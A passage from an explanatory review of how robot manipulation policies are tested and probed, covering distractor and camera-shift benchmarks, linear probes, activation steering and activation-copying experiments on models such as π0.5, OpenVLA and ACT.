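The paper's settings blur about 70 per cent of each test image, so, as with edited keypoints, the policy may change its action partly because the input is unfamiliar. Blurring can also remove too little. A blurred red cup is still a red patch in roughly the right place, so a policy that finds the cup by its colour may hardly change its action. What fills the masked region can matter a great deal too. In the region masks of Shi and colleagues, erasing the gripper lowered π0.5's performance far more than blackening it.

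The paper chose its number of masks and keep probability because they changed the actions least. This favours gentle masks, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid strange images, but doesn't show that the resulting map is accurate. The score also covers only one action at a time, and a policy that computes new actions many times during a reach may correct a small deviation before it affects the grasp.

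### Removing distractors while the robot works

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced an earlier method that uses masking to decide how to edit the image during a task. The method is called BYOVLA, for "bring your own VLA", because it works with an existing policy without retraining it.

In BYOVLA, GPT-4o first lists the things in the scene that don't matter for the task, and a segmentation model outlines them. BYOVLA then blurs one listed object at a time and measures how far the predicted hand movement shifts. If the average shift is at least 2 mm, an image-editing model removes the object and fills in the background. For backgrounds, BYOVLA adds noise instead of blur, uses a threshold of 1 mm, and recolours the region. In most experiments, it ran the sensitivity test only once, at the start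 of each attempt.

This test leaves everything else visible and compares each masked image with the intact one, so a wall that the policy ignores should score close to zero. The test can miss cases like the cup and its shadow, where either region alone is enough. Octo, one of the two policies in the experiments, samples its actions, so its output can vary even when the image stays the same. An ignored object can therefore get a positive score, and the threshold has to be higher than the scores this random variation produces. Hancock and colleagues set their threshold partly through trial runs in their own toy kitchen.

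Octo had to put a carrot on a yellow plate, and it succeeded 67 per cent of the time in the clear scene. Adding five irrelevant objects cut its success rate by 40 per cent, and BYOVLA restored it. The carrot's starting position varied by only 1 to 3 cm, less than the width of the open gripper, so a fixed reach might have been enough. Yet the added objects made the arm close too early or miss, which is good evidence that they influenced the movement.

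Painting out every irrelevant object worked less well for Octo than painting out only the ones it was sensitive to. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo had seen cluttered scenes in training, so the editing errors did more harm than the clutter. In one example, Octo succeeded when a towel, an orange and a doughnut were painted out, but failed when a knife and a green cup were painted out too. Both methods improved OpenVLA's success at putting an eggplant in a pot by 20 to 25 per cent. Using a Grad-CAM map from a middle layer of Octo to choose the objects didn't restore its success, and in the example image the map missed most of the objects that affected the action.

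### Adding objects that resemble the target

An experimenter who can change the scene itself doesn't need to replace pixels. Adding a second cup to the table, for example, produces an ordinary camera image, though the image may still differ from anything in the demonstrations. *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the ACT policy this way and recorded the stage at which it failed.

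The researchers trained ACT on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, in scenes without competing objects. In the harder task, the robot had to pick up an object and place it in a receptacle, and both started in random positions. The researchers then added competing objects that shared the target's colour, its shape, or neither. They measured how often the policy picked up the right object, how often it lifted the object after picking it, and how often it placed the object correctly after lifting it.

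| Harder task | Picked correctly | Placed correctly after lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Three added objects of the target's colour | 39.2% | 95.5% |
| Two added receptacles of the target's shape | 97.5% | 33.9% |

Without competitors, ACT completed the whole task in 99.7 per cent of attempts. With the same-coloured objects, it still lifted the object in 93.8 per cent of the attempts where it chose the right one. So it could still carry out the movements, and it failed mostly by choosing the wrong target. It was most sensitive to colour when choosing the object and to shape when choosing the receptacle, although Chavan and colleagues caution that this pattern may be specific to the items they used.

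The placing rate of 33.9 per cent is almost exactly what a random choice among three receptacles would give. The picking rate is higher than the 25 per cent expected from a random choice among four objects. The rates for later stages need some caution because they include only attempts that passed the earlier ones, and in many of those the competitors may have been far from the target.

In the demonstrations, nothing competed with the target, so the policy could find it by colour alone. Pasting artificial competitors into the training images made colour a less reliable cue and raised success on the harder task from 14.0 to 64.0 per cent with a mixture of object and receptacle competitors present.

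A further version, ACT-Modified, reached 88.5 per cent. It also has one attention head trained to attend to the relevant object, and it receives a small picture of the current target, which is first the object and then the receptacle. On a real robot arm with competitors present, it succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts at the harder task, while standard ACT failed in all 20. In clear scenes, the two did about equally well, with 15 and 16 successes.

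### Swapping the picture of the target

In a separate cup-selection experiment, Chavan and colleagues gave the policy a small picture of the distractor instead of the target. The policy then selected the distractor in 35 to 91 per cent of attempts, up from 0 to 1 per cent. The picture contains no coordinates, so it can influence the choice only through the object's appearance, and the policy still has to find that object in the camera image.

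This resembles the keypoint swap in the cup example, but with a picture replaced instead of a coordinate. It shows that the picture influences which object the arm goes for. However, the results range widely, and at the low end the arm failed to select the newly pictured object in about two thirds of attempts. The picture is also an input that the experimenters supply, which is easier to replace cleanly than a value the policy computes.

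### Ignoring distractors is not enough

A policy whose internal state stays the same when distractors appear is not necessarily robust. Chavan and colleagues compared the state of ACT's decoder, the part that produces the actions, in matching scenes with and without competitors. They also used the silhouette score to measure how clearly this state separated scenes with the receptacle on the left from scenes with it on the right. The score is near 0 when the two groups overlap and near 1 when they are well apart.

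| Policy | Change caused by competitors | Left–right separation | Placed correctly after lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT | 0.1993 | 0.0095 | 33.3% |
| Pasted competitors in training | 0.0011 | 0.0889 | 66.3% |
| ACT-Modified | 0.0125 | 0.2037 | 100.0% |

The policy trained with pasted competitors is the least affected by distractors, yet it places the object worse than ACT-Modified. Being unaffected by distractors doesn't show that a policy has located the receptacle, since a policy with its cameras switched off would be unaffected too. Placement follows the left–right separation more closely than it follows resistance to distractors, which makes sense if the policy needs the receptacle's position. However, this correlation is across only three policies, and ACT-Modified also had the picture of the receptacle, which could also explain its better placement.

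### What should happen when the cup, the plate or the camera moves

Adding a blue cup tests whether the policy can tell the two cups apart. Moving objects tests which spatial relation guides the arm. The table shows where the arm would reach under each of four simple rules, assuming the red cup was always in the same place relative to the plate during training. In the last column, no object moves, but the camera turns slightly, so the whole scene shifts in the image as if it had moved 5 cm to the left.

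| What guides the reach | Cup moves 5 cm left | Cup and plate move 5 cm left | Camera turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup's position relative to the gripper | To the cup | To the cup | To the cup |
| Plate's position relative to the gripper, plus the usual gap to the cup | 5 cm right of the cup | To the cup | To the cup |
| Cup's absolute position in the image | To the cup | To the cup | 5 cm left of the cup |
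| Memorized path | 5 cm right of the cup | 5 cm right of the cup | To the cup |

No single column distinguishes all four rules. Following a memorized path is the best possible response to a turned camera, so success under a new view doesn't by itself show that the policy locates the cup. Moving only the cup can't distinguish a memorized path from one guided by the plate. The direction of a miss also helps distinguish the rules, but most benchmarks record only success or failure.

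A real policy can combine these rules. A wrist camera also complicates the last column because it moves with the hand, so its image shows the cup's position relative to the gripper even when someone turns the other camera.

### Position tests in LIBERO-PRO

*RageVLA* (2026) describes in detail the two position tests in LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. One test swaps the starting areas of objects. The other moves only the object to be picked up, in steps along one axis of the table.

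In the second test, which corresponds to moving the cup alone, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues saw the arm go to the object's old position even after small shifts. This rules out a policy guided mainly by the object's current position, but the arm could be following either a memorized path or a path guided by another object, such as the basket. Moving the target and its destination together by the same distance would distinguish these two explanations, but neither of LIBERO-PRO's position tests does this. *RageVLA* notes that the unit is undefined, so it is hard to tell how much of the tolerance for small shifts comes from the width of the gripper.

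Exchanging objects tests something different, because it puts another object where the target used to be. *APT* treats it as a test of whether the policy uses the instruction to find the target or relies on usual positions. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts after such position changes, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. The policy was evidently either grasping whatever it detected in the usual place or not using the image at all.

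### Position and camera tests in LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to the layout in *LIBERO-Plus*. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), LIBERO-PRO exchanges the objects' locations, whereas LIBERO-Plus keeps the objects but shifts the target and adds distractors. The shifts preserve any relation that the task depends on, so a bowl described as next to the cookie box stays next to it.

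Fei and colleagues also moved the main camera and changed the arm's starting pose. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the policies they tested.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 |
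| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |

The layout column combines two changes, adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target. For five of the ten policies, including π0, adding objects reduced success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies rely more on remembered positions than on recognising objects.

This result may be compatible with the ACT experiments, even though added objects were very disruptive there. In the harder ACT task, the target could be anywhere, so the policy had to find it by its appearance and could mistake another object for it. A policy that goes to a memorized position is less likely to be misled by new objects elsewhere on the table, so tolerance of distractors can be a sign of memorization. The added objects in LIBERO-Plus also came from a general collection of 416, so most of them probably looked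 little like the target.

The camera results don't fit a purely memorized path, because a policy replaying one should succeed from any view. Success also fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames. Both benchmarks fit better with a policy that recognises the scene as a whole and then runs the motion that goes with it. Such a policy would send the arm to the old position when one object moves, and would fail when the entire view looks unfamiliar.

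Using the cup's absolute position in the image would also explain why performance fell when the camera was moved. But the camera was sometimes moved as far as 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance, and many policies would struggle with such views whatever spatial rule they had learned. Turning the camera slightly and recording where the arm went would test this explanation better.

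When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7 per cent of attempts with a wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without one. When the main camera's image was replaced by black and the wrist image was left intact, three policies still succeeded in 43.0 to 67.3 per cent of attempts. This suggests that these policies get much of the information they need from the wrist camera, which shows objects relative to the hand.

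More recent policies do better on these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy, trained on the official demonstrations, achieves 87.8 per cent success across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus and 96.2 per cent when the arm starts in a different position. The paper notes that its method is not enough by itself to handle changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

Fei and colleagues improved the camera result by training on altered scenes. They replayed the recorded actions of the original demonstrations under new camera views, lighting and other changes, and kept the attempts that still succeeded. Further training on more than 20,000 of these recordings raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a moved camera from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. But the same arm movement was correct under every new view, and the recordings included no moved targets. The training could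 therefore have taught the policy to find objects from any angle, to rely on its wrist camera, or to pay less attention to the images and follow a familiar path. Distinguishing these explanations would require moving the target and the camera in the same test.

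## Reading and editing the policy's internal activations

When a robot told to pick up the red cup reaches for a different one, its policy may have lost the information that the cup should be red, or kept that information without using it. Researchers can't distinguish these two failures by changing the scene, so they study the policy's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. They use probes to read information from the activations, and they edit the activations to see whether the robot's action changes.

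### What a linear probe measures

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property from a policy's activations, while the policy itself stays fixed. To read the requested object from an activation vector h, a linear probe computes a score for every candidate object c,

score_c = w_c · h + b_c,

and picks the object with the highest score. Training sets w_c and b_c using labelled examples, and the probe's accuracy on new examples shows how well it works.

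High probe accuracy shows that h contains the information in a simple form, but not that later layers use it. Suppose h consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the instruction names the red cup and −1 if it names the blue one, and the second is the direction of the reach. If the next layer gives the first number a weight of zero, the probe still identifies the named cup every time, but the number it reads has no effect on the arm.

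The choice of tokens also affects how to interpret a probe's result. Decoding "red" from the activations of the instruction tokens only recovers a word the experimenter typed. Decoding the red cup's location from the same activations would be more informative, because the text doesn't contain it.

### Asking for another object in the same scene

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with a test of whether policies follow instructions. Each of the ten scenes in LIBERO-Object has six objects within reach, and its standard instruction always names the same one. The researchers kept the scene and the robot's starting pose unchanged and asked for each of the other five objects in turn, for example the milk instead of the ketchup.

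Two of the four policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are VLAs. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images. The researchers repeated the test with the two VLAs on a real robot, using six scenes with six objects each. The table gives percentages of attempts. "Went for" means the robot committed to approaching the object or tried to handle it.

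| Policy | Setting | Went for original object | Completed task with it | Went for requested object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 86.5 | 69.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 80.8 | 74.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 96.5 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 94.2 | 90.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
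| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 96.3 | 84.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

A policy picking at random among the six objects would choose the requested one about 17 per cent of the time, so every policy did worse than chance. The policies could still carry out the task, but they usually did so with the wrong object.

The instruction did have some effect. When the researchers replaced every object name with a random noun, π0.5 still completed the original task in 96.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 69.5 per cent when the instruction named another visible object. For the other three policies, success rates in these two conditions differed by less than four percentage points. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence reduced success on LIBERO-Object to between 49.2 and 87.0 per cent. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, it reduced success to 12 per cent or less.

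### The requested object is present in the activations

Jiang and colleagues then trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. For each combination of scene and requested object, they averaged the activations of the instruction tokens at each layer. One probe predicted the requested object and another predicted the scene. Both were almost always right, in simulation and in the real scenes, before and after fine-tuning.

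Decoding the requested object from the instruction tokens is a modest finding. The instructions differ only in the object's name, so the probe would fail only if the network had erased that name. Decoding the scene is more informative. In the real-robot set, the same six instructions appear with every scene, so the scene information in the instruction tokens must have come from the camera images. Neither probe tests whether the policy has located the requested object.

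Fine-tuning did change how the activations are organised. The researchers split the activations into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation the scene explained beyond what the requested object explained, and vice versa. From layer 2 onward, fine-tuning increased the scene's share in all 12 components and reduced the object's share. A probe can miss this change because it can give a large weight to a weak signal. Even if the requested object accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation, a probe can identify it every time as long as other variation doesn't obscure that signal.

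The researchers also tested whether the new instruction affects the computation of the action. Normally, only the last layer's output goes through the final step that turns activations into actions. Their layerwise action readout applies this step to every earlier layer too, as if the computation ended there. At each layer they calculated

D = (1/d) ‖â_new − â_original‖²,

the average squared difference between the d action values predicted under the new and original instructions. The images, robot state and starting noise were the same in both cases. In all four policies, D was generally smallest when the new noun named something absent from the scene, larger when it named another visible object, and largest for a random sentence.

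The new instruction therefore reached the action computation. But D measures only the size of a change, so a predicted movement that ends 2 cm closer to the milk can give the same D as one that ends 2 cm further away. The measurements also come from a single successful rollout per policy. In addition, the earlier layers were not trained to produce actions through the final step.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much of the action expert's attention input comes from the instruction, weighting each token by the size of its contribution. In π0.5, the share was 25.6 to 27.9 per cent on LIBERO and 9.7 per cent on the real robot. They call this contribution relatively weak, which is debatable because the camera images supply hundreds of tokens and an instruction perhaps a dozen, and choosing among six objects takes little information. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause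 of the failure.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar gap between what five VLAs encode and what they use. In the late layers of each model, a probe could identify the type of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet the models depended on the prompt to very different degrees. With an empty prompt on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0 per cent of attempts, while π0.5 fell from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent and SmolVLA from 89.2 per cent to zero. Even π0.5 did not reliably follow the prompt's meaning, and when told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

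### What averaging over tokens destroys

Jiang and colleagues applied their probes to activations averaged over tokens, which discards the differences between tokens. Grant and colleagues measured how much those differences affect the robot's behaviour. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, in the hope that some features will have a recognisable meaning. They then ran the policy with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations.

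π0.5 uses 50 action tokens to represent the 50 actions in a chunk. The policy succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts when the autoencoder reconstructed each token separately, but in only 3 per cent when it reconstructed their average. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 80 to 7 per cent. The usual measure of reconstruction quality did not reveal this failure, since the reconstruction in π0.5 captured more than 95 per cent of the variance. According to Grant and colleagues, averaging removes the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

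Other policies still worked with the average. SmolVLA did about equally well either way, and X-VLA did better with the average (80 against 51 per cent). OpenVLA-OFT also no longer collapsed when the researchers used the reconstruction to correct the original activations instead of replacing them. So an average may hold enough information for a probe, even in a policy that fails when the same average replaces its activations.

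### Steering along a probe's direction

Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the policy runs. If the vector is a multiple α of a probe's direction w, a small shift changes the action a by about

a(h + αw) − a(h) ≈ α (∂a/∂h) w.

The probe's accuracy depends on how well w separates the labelled examples. The effect of steering also depends on ∂a/∂h, the action's sensitivity to the activations, which isn't used to train the probe. In the example with two numbers, w points along the first number, and the action has zero sensitivity to that number.

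Buurmeijer and colleagues found directions in models' activations that predict a robot's actions and can be used to change them. They used probes to predict the robot's state and upcoming action from the activations of four vision-language-action models (VLAs). The probes predicted the state more accurately, explaining 81 to 100 per cent of the variance in the hand's position. Some of this accuracy may be trivial, since some of the models receive the robot's pose as input. The researchers then shifted the activations of π0 and π0-FAST along the directions that predict actions. Larger shifts generally produced larger average changes in the commanded movement, but the gripper command responded less regularly.

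For complete rollouts with π0.5, they used a controller that makes the smallest sufficient change. Let ξ be the probe's current reading and ξ_min the lower limit of the desired range. If ξ is too low, the controller adds

u = (ξ_min − ξ) w / ‖w‖²

to every token, which raises the probe's reading to exactly ξ_min. If the reading is already in range, it adds nothing. All tokens get the same shift, so the differences between them survive. The formula guarantees the probe's reading but not the arm's behaviour, which the researchers tested separately. The table shows how often the robot behaved as desired, in per cent. The value-vector method, an earlier technique by Häon and colleagues, overwrites selected activations.

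| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded prompt | Value vectors | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana over a metal fork | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

Each real-robot figure comes from 50 attempts, so chance can't explain a rise from about half to all 50. These directions clearly influence what the robot does, but their meaning is less certain. The probes were fitted to rollouts of the unmodified policy. If the banana tended to lie on the left in those rollouts, a direction meaning "reach left" would predict that the robot picks the banana, and steering along it would make the robot do so. Successful steering also doesn't show that the policy normally uses this direction to choose, since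 a strong enough push might override a choice that the policy usually makes in another way.

### Copying activations from one run into another

An interchange intervention replaces some of the policy's activations with values recorded in another run, rather than constructed ones. The researcher runs the policy on scenes A and B with the same starting noise and stores the activations. The policy then runs on scene A again, but with the activations of chosen tokens at a chosen layer copied from the run on scene B. If the arm now reaches for a different object, the copied activations influenced the choice. This method supplies specific alternative values, whereas attention knockout only removes a connection. It works like editing a keypoint or a line of reasoning text, except that the values being changed have no label.

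In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) copied activations from runs with the correct instruction into runs with an altered one to find where language influences the action-producing parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They measured how far this moved the prediction back towards the demonstrated action. Both models reacted little to more abstract wording or to instructions that named absent objects, but strongly to an empty instruction or a reversed direction, such as "right" instead of "left". In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had some of the largest effects but left the overall pattern of activations comparatively unchanged, so the size of a change in the activations is a poor guide to its influence.

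A single copy can show that something mattered without revealing what it was. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) addresses this with a small model of how a policy should choose its target. The visual variable V records where each object is, the semantic variable S records which object the instruction requests, and the geometric variable G is the resulting target location:

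G = V(S)

Suppose the red cup is on the left, the blue cup is on the right, and the instruction asks for the red cup. The table shows which side the arm should reach for, depending on which variable the copied activations carry.

| Variable copied | A: other run has swapped cups and asks for blue | B: other run has the same cups and asks for blue | C: other run has swapped cups and asks for red |
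|---|---|---|---|
| V, the layout | Right | Left | Right |
| S, the requested object | Right | Right | Left |
| G, the target location | Left | Right | Right |

In comparison A, for example, the other run's target is the blue cup, which is on the left in that run. Copying only "blue" sends the arm to the blue cup on the right in the present scene, while copying only "left" leaves the arm's target unchanged. No single comparison separates all three variables, but each variable produces a different pattern across the three comparisons.

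*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* applied these comparisons to π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, using 13 pairs of household objects. It measures how far the copy moves the predicted path:

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

Here τ_o is the original path, τ_patch is the path after the copy, and τ_ref is the path the policy takes when asked for the other object in the same scene. E is 0 if the copy doesn't move the path towards the other object, and 1 if it moves it all the way. Unlike D in the layerwise readout, E takes direction into account. An average E of 0.5 could mean that the arm switches cups completely in half the runs, or that it aims between them in every run.

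### Where the selected location is carried

Different tokens and layers carried the three variables. In the early layers, copying image tokens produced the pattern for V, with E close to 1 for the camera that mattered most. Copying the object's name produced the pattern for S. In the middle and late layers, copying text tokens produced the pattern for G. The instruction is the same in both runs of comparison C, yet copying these text tokens could still redirect the arm, so they must have contained information from the image.

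Text tokens other than the object's name also carried the location. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, copying four text tokens kept 89 per cent of the effect of copying all the text tokens that the search covered. The four were the object's name, the full stop after the task sentence, the word "The" that followed it, and a later "the". Tokens with no meaning of their own may carry information that the action expert needs, which might help explain why blocking an opening marker and a line break hurt π0.5 more than blocking the instruction in the knockout experiments of Shi and colleagues.

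In π0.5, image tokens in the middle layers also carried the selected location. Copying them from one run to the other redirected the arm even in comparison B, where both runs have identical images. This is possible because image tokens in π0.5 can attend to the instruction. The same copy had no effect in the other two policies, whose image tokens cannot attend to the instruction. The result for π0.5 fits the route-blocking test by Zhang and colleagues.

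The paper also looked for the layers from which the action expert reads the location. Replacing what the expert reads from layer 24 of MolmoBot gave an E above 0.5, and replacing a three-layer window around it gave nearly 0.7. Replacing three-layer windows gave an E above 0.7 in π0.5 and above 0.4 in MolmoAct2. Most other single layers had little influence. In comparison A, the absolute value of E never exceeded 0.022, which is the pattern for G.

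That alone could be misleading, because copying every token transfers both the layout and the requested object, and the expert could combine them into the same location. The paper therefore copied the image tokens, the noun and all text tokens separately. At these layers, E stayed within 0.05 of zero in comparison A but ranged from 0.42 to 0.88 in B and C. This makes the simpler reading, that the expert receives an already selected location, much more convincing.

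To test these findings in complete tasks, the researchers trained a version of MolmoBot whose action expert reads only from layers 23 to 25. Its success rate averaged 46.7 per cent over 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9 per cent for the original with all 36 connections, and it needed a third less computation. After the same amount of further training, the original model reached 44.5 per cent when reading from layer 24 alone and 17.8 per cent when reading from layer 12 alone. Layer 12 is a weak comparison, because the network has done only a third of its processing by then. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 attempts with three layers and 64 of 100 with all 18.

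The retrained policies need only a few connections, but the original policy may still use others. Replacing what the expert reads from every layer except the strongest few still shifted the path appreciably. Successful copying shows that a location can influence the path through these tokens and layers, but the location may also be stored elsewhere. The copying experiments also cover only the first moment of an episode and two possible locations, so they provide little evidence about how the policy grasps an object or corrects a miss.

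### When the copied activations already contain the movement

Copying activations from one run into another shows less about how a policy made its choice when the copying happens later in the network. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into runs of a different task in a different scene, overwriting all 50 action tokens in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at every time step. The robot's movement followed the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, and the requested task succeeded in 2.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that the policy runs "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

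But layer 17 is the last of the expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0), and only a normalisation and a projection then turn its activations into actions. Copying the activations of every action token at that layer is close to replaying a recorded movement, which would not depend on the new scene however the policy had originally chosen it.

The same objection applies to the test on a real robot arm, where the researchers also reused the recorded starting noise. With the copied activations, the arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts. Without the copied activations, it went to the new position, so this policy did follow the object in ordinary operation. Tests that move objects without copying activations, such as those in LIBERO-PRO,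 are better evidence of memorised positions.

Grant and colleagues did rule out another explanation, that any strong disturbance would trigger a familiar movement. Copied activations lay much further from the policy's normal activations than ordinary ones did (an average distance of 46.9 versus 18.0 in layer 16). But random vectors of the same length, which lay at least as far away, moved the arm towards the recorded task no more often than chance. The effect therefore depended on the content of the copied activations, even though normal use would never combine one scene's images with another scene's activations.

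Negative results need similar care. The researchers could often tell which of four tasks the policy was doing from 20 of the 1,024 dimensions in layer 17. Copying only these dimensions from another task left success at 100 per cent for three pairs of tasks and 67 per cent for a fourth. This does not establish that the policy leaves the task information unused, because copying 15 dimensions associated with the action itself had equally little effect. Both copies may have been too small, or other dimensions may have held the same information.

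### Why some policies use the instruction and others do not

π0.5 appears on both sides of the evidence. In the causal analysis, changing the requested object redirected its arm. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, it usually didn't. The architecture therefore allows the instruction to select the target but doesn't ensure it.

Training data is the most likely reason. In LIBERO-Object, each scene comes with one target, so a policy can learn which object to fetch from the scene alone. The causal analysis could measure E only where the other instruction produced a different path, which favours policies and scenes in which language has an effect. Its chain from V and S to G describes how π0.5 can choose a target, but the chain may not survive fine-tuning on LIBERO.

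Another experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests that the instruction can still influence the policy's actions after fine-tuning if the scene alone doesn't determine the task. They removed the instruction in scenes with several possible goals and edited the activations in the vision-language part of the policy at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of the five architectures, the edit restored the policy's choice of the intended task, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

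## When keypoint coordinates do not carry the decision

Activations have no labels, so researchers need probes and edits to learn what they contain. A keypoint is easier to inspect, because anyone can draw it on the camera image and see whether it lands on the red cup, but the drawing can mislead in four ways. The point may follow something other than the cup. It may land on the cup only because an earlier layer has already selected that cup as the target. Its exact value may encode information besides the cup's position. Or the policy may locate the cup through computation that doesn't use the point.

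### Points that settle on the table or on moving stripes

In *GAP*, Buoso, Protopapa and colleagues (2026) studied spatial softmax with very few demonstrations. They froze a pretrained encoder and trained only a diffusion policy and a small adapter, which outputs 16 keypoints per camera. They observed that the keypoints stick to objects when there are 200 or more demonstrations, but with very few, they tend to settle on high-contrast, static parts of the scene, such as the texture of the table. They attribute this to the action loss, which gives only weak and indirect guidance about where in the image the keypoints should be.

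Keypoints that look stuck to the table may move slightly, because spatial softmax averages positions. This could explain why training would favour them, since a coordinate that never changes can't help to predict anything. Suppose a channel puts 95 per cent of its weight on a knot in the wood and 5 per cent on the red cup, with coordinates running from −1 to 1. If the cup moves by 0.4, the point moves by 0.02, which is less than a pixel in an 84-pixel image and too little to notice on a drawing. With only 15 demonstrations, though, a shift that small may be enough to identify which demonstration the scene resembles.

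Buoso and colleagues measured success rates, and did not report how many points lay on the table. Their remedy provides indirect evidence. GAP (Geometric Anchor Pre-training) trains the adapter before the policy learns any actions, using 100 simulated recordings of a robot lifting a cube, along with the simulator's outlines of the objects. For each group of points assigned to an object, it minimises

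L = 0.3 ‖p̄ − c‖² + 0.5 (σ − 0.8 √(A/π))² + 2 L_div

Here p̄ is the points' average position, c is the centre of the object's outline, σ is the points' average distance from p̄, and A is the outline's area. The first term pulls the points as a group onto the object, the second spreads them to roughly the object's size, and L_div penalises points that are too close together.

With 30 demonstrations, GAP raised success on the Square task from 23 to 37 per cent, and on a cube-stacking task from 28 to 61 per cent. With 100 demonstrations of Square, the difference shrank to 68 against 64 per cent, as one would expect if more data also keeps the points on objects. The extra pretraining data doesn't explain the gain, because an adapter trained to predict actions on the same cube-lifting task did slightly worse than one without any pretraining. Dropping only the spread term lowered success on Square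 from 37 to 24 per cent, so the points have to cover the object well, not just be near it. We can't tell from success rates how much of the original problem came from points falling on the table.

Movement can also attract keypoints. Gopalakrishnan, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Unsupervised Object Keypoint Learning using Local Spatial Predictability*, compared two methods that learn keypoints from Atari images without using actions. Transporter (2019) learns keypoints that help reconstruct one frame from another, so it favours regions that change between frames. PermaKey, their own method, trains a network to predict the features of each patch from those of its eight neighbours, then places keypoints where the prediction fails, often at the edge of an object.

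The researchers added coloured strips at random positions in each frame. Transporter put many of its points on the strips, while PermaKey's stayed on the game's objects because the strips were easy to predict after training. In the game Seaquest, agents using Transporter's points scored 357 with the strips and 455 without them, while agents using PermaKey's points scored 562 with the strips and 520 without them. In Ms. Pac-Man, both kinds of agent lost about half their score, perhaps because the strips hid the fruit. Each score comes from only three trained agents and varies a lot, so the images with the points drawn on them are better evidence than the scores.

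Transporter's agents learned nothing in Battlezone, where the viewpoint shifts, so movement no longer distinguishes objects from the background. A robot's wrist camera could cause the same problem, since the whole view changes as the hand moves. PermaKey is biased towards whatever its network predicts poorly, and in the game Frostbite it placed keypoints on the scoreboard.

An engineer can check for this kind of error by moving one object at a time and recording which points move with it, and by how much. Cramer and colleagues used a tracking error that measures this over whole trajectories.

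### When the encoder has already chosen

In *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested the common view among engineers that the visual encoder locates objects and the later layers determine what to do. They studied policies whose encoders end in spatial softmax, using pairs of tasks with similar scenes but different movements. In one pair, the arm reaches for the closest mug in one task and for a box of Spam in the other.

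1. They trained a separate policy on each task, with the encoder learning from the action loss.
2. They took the encoder from the first task, froze it, and trained a new action-producing part on the second task.
3. They compared the result with the policy trained entirely on the second task.

If an encoder represents only what is in the scene, the borrowed encoder should work about as well. The table shows success rates on the second task, in per cent, for a simple network and a diffusion policy.

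| Second task | Action-producing part | Own encoder | Borrowed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulation) | Simple network | 35 | 5 |
| Nut assembly (simulation) | Diffusion | 54 | 35 |
| Pick and place (simulation) | Simple network | 12 | 1 |
| Pick and place (simulation) | Diffusion | 36 | 10 |
| Ball into bucket (real robot) | Simple network | 70 | 0 |
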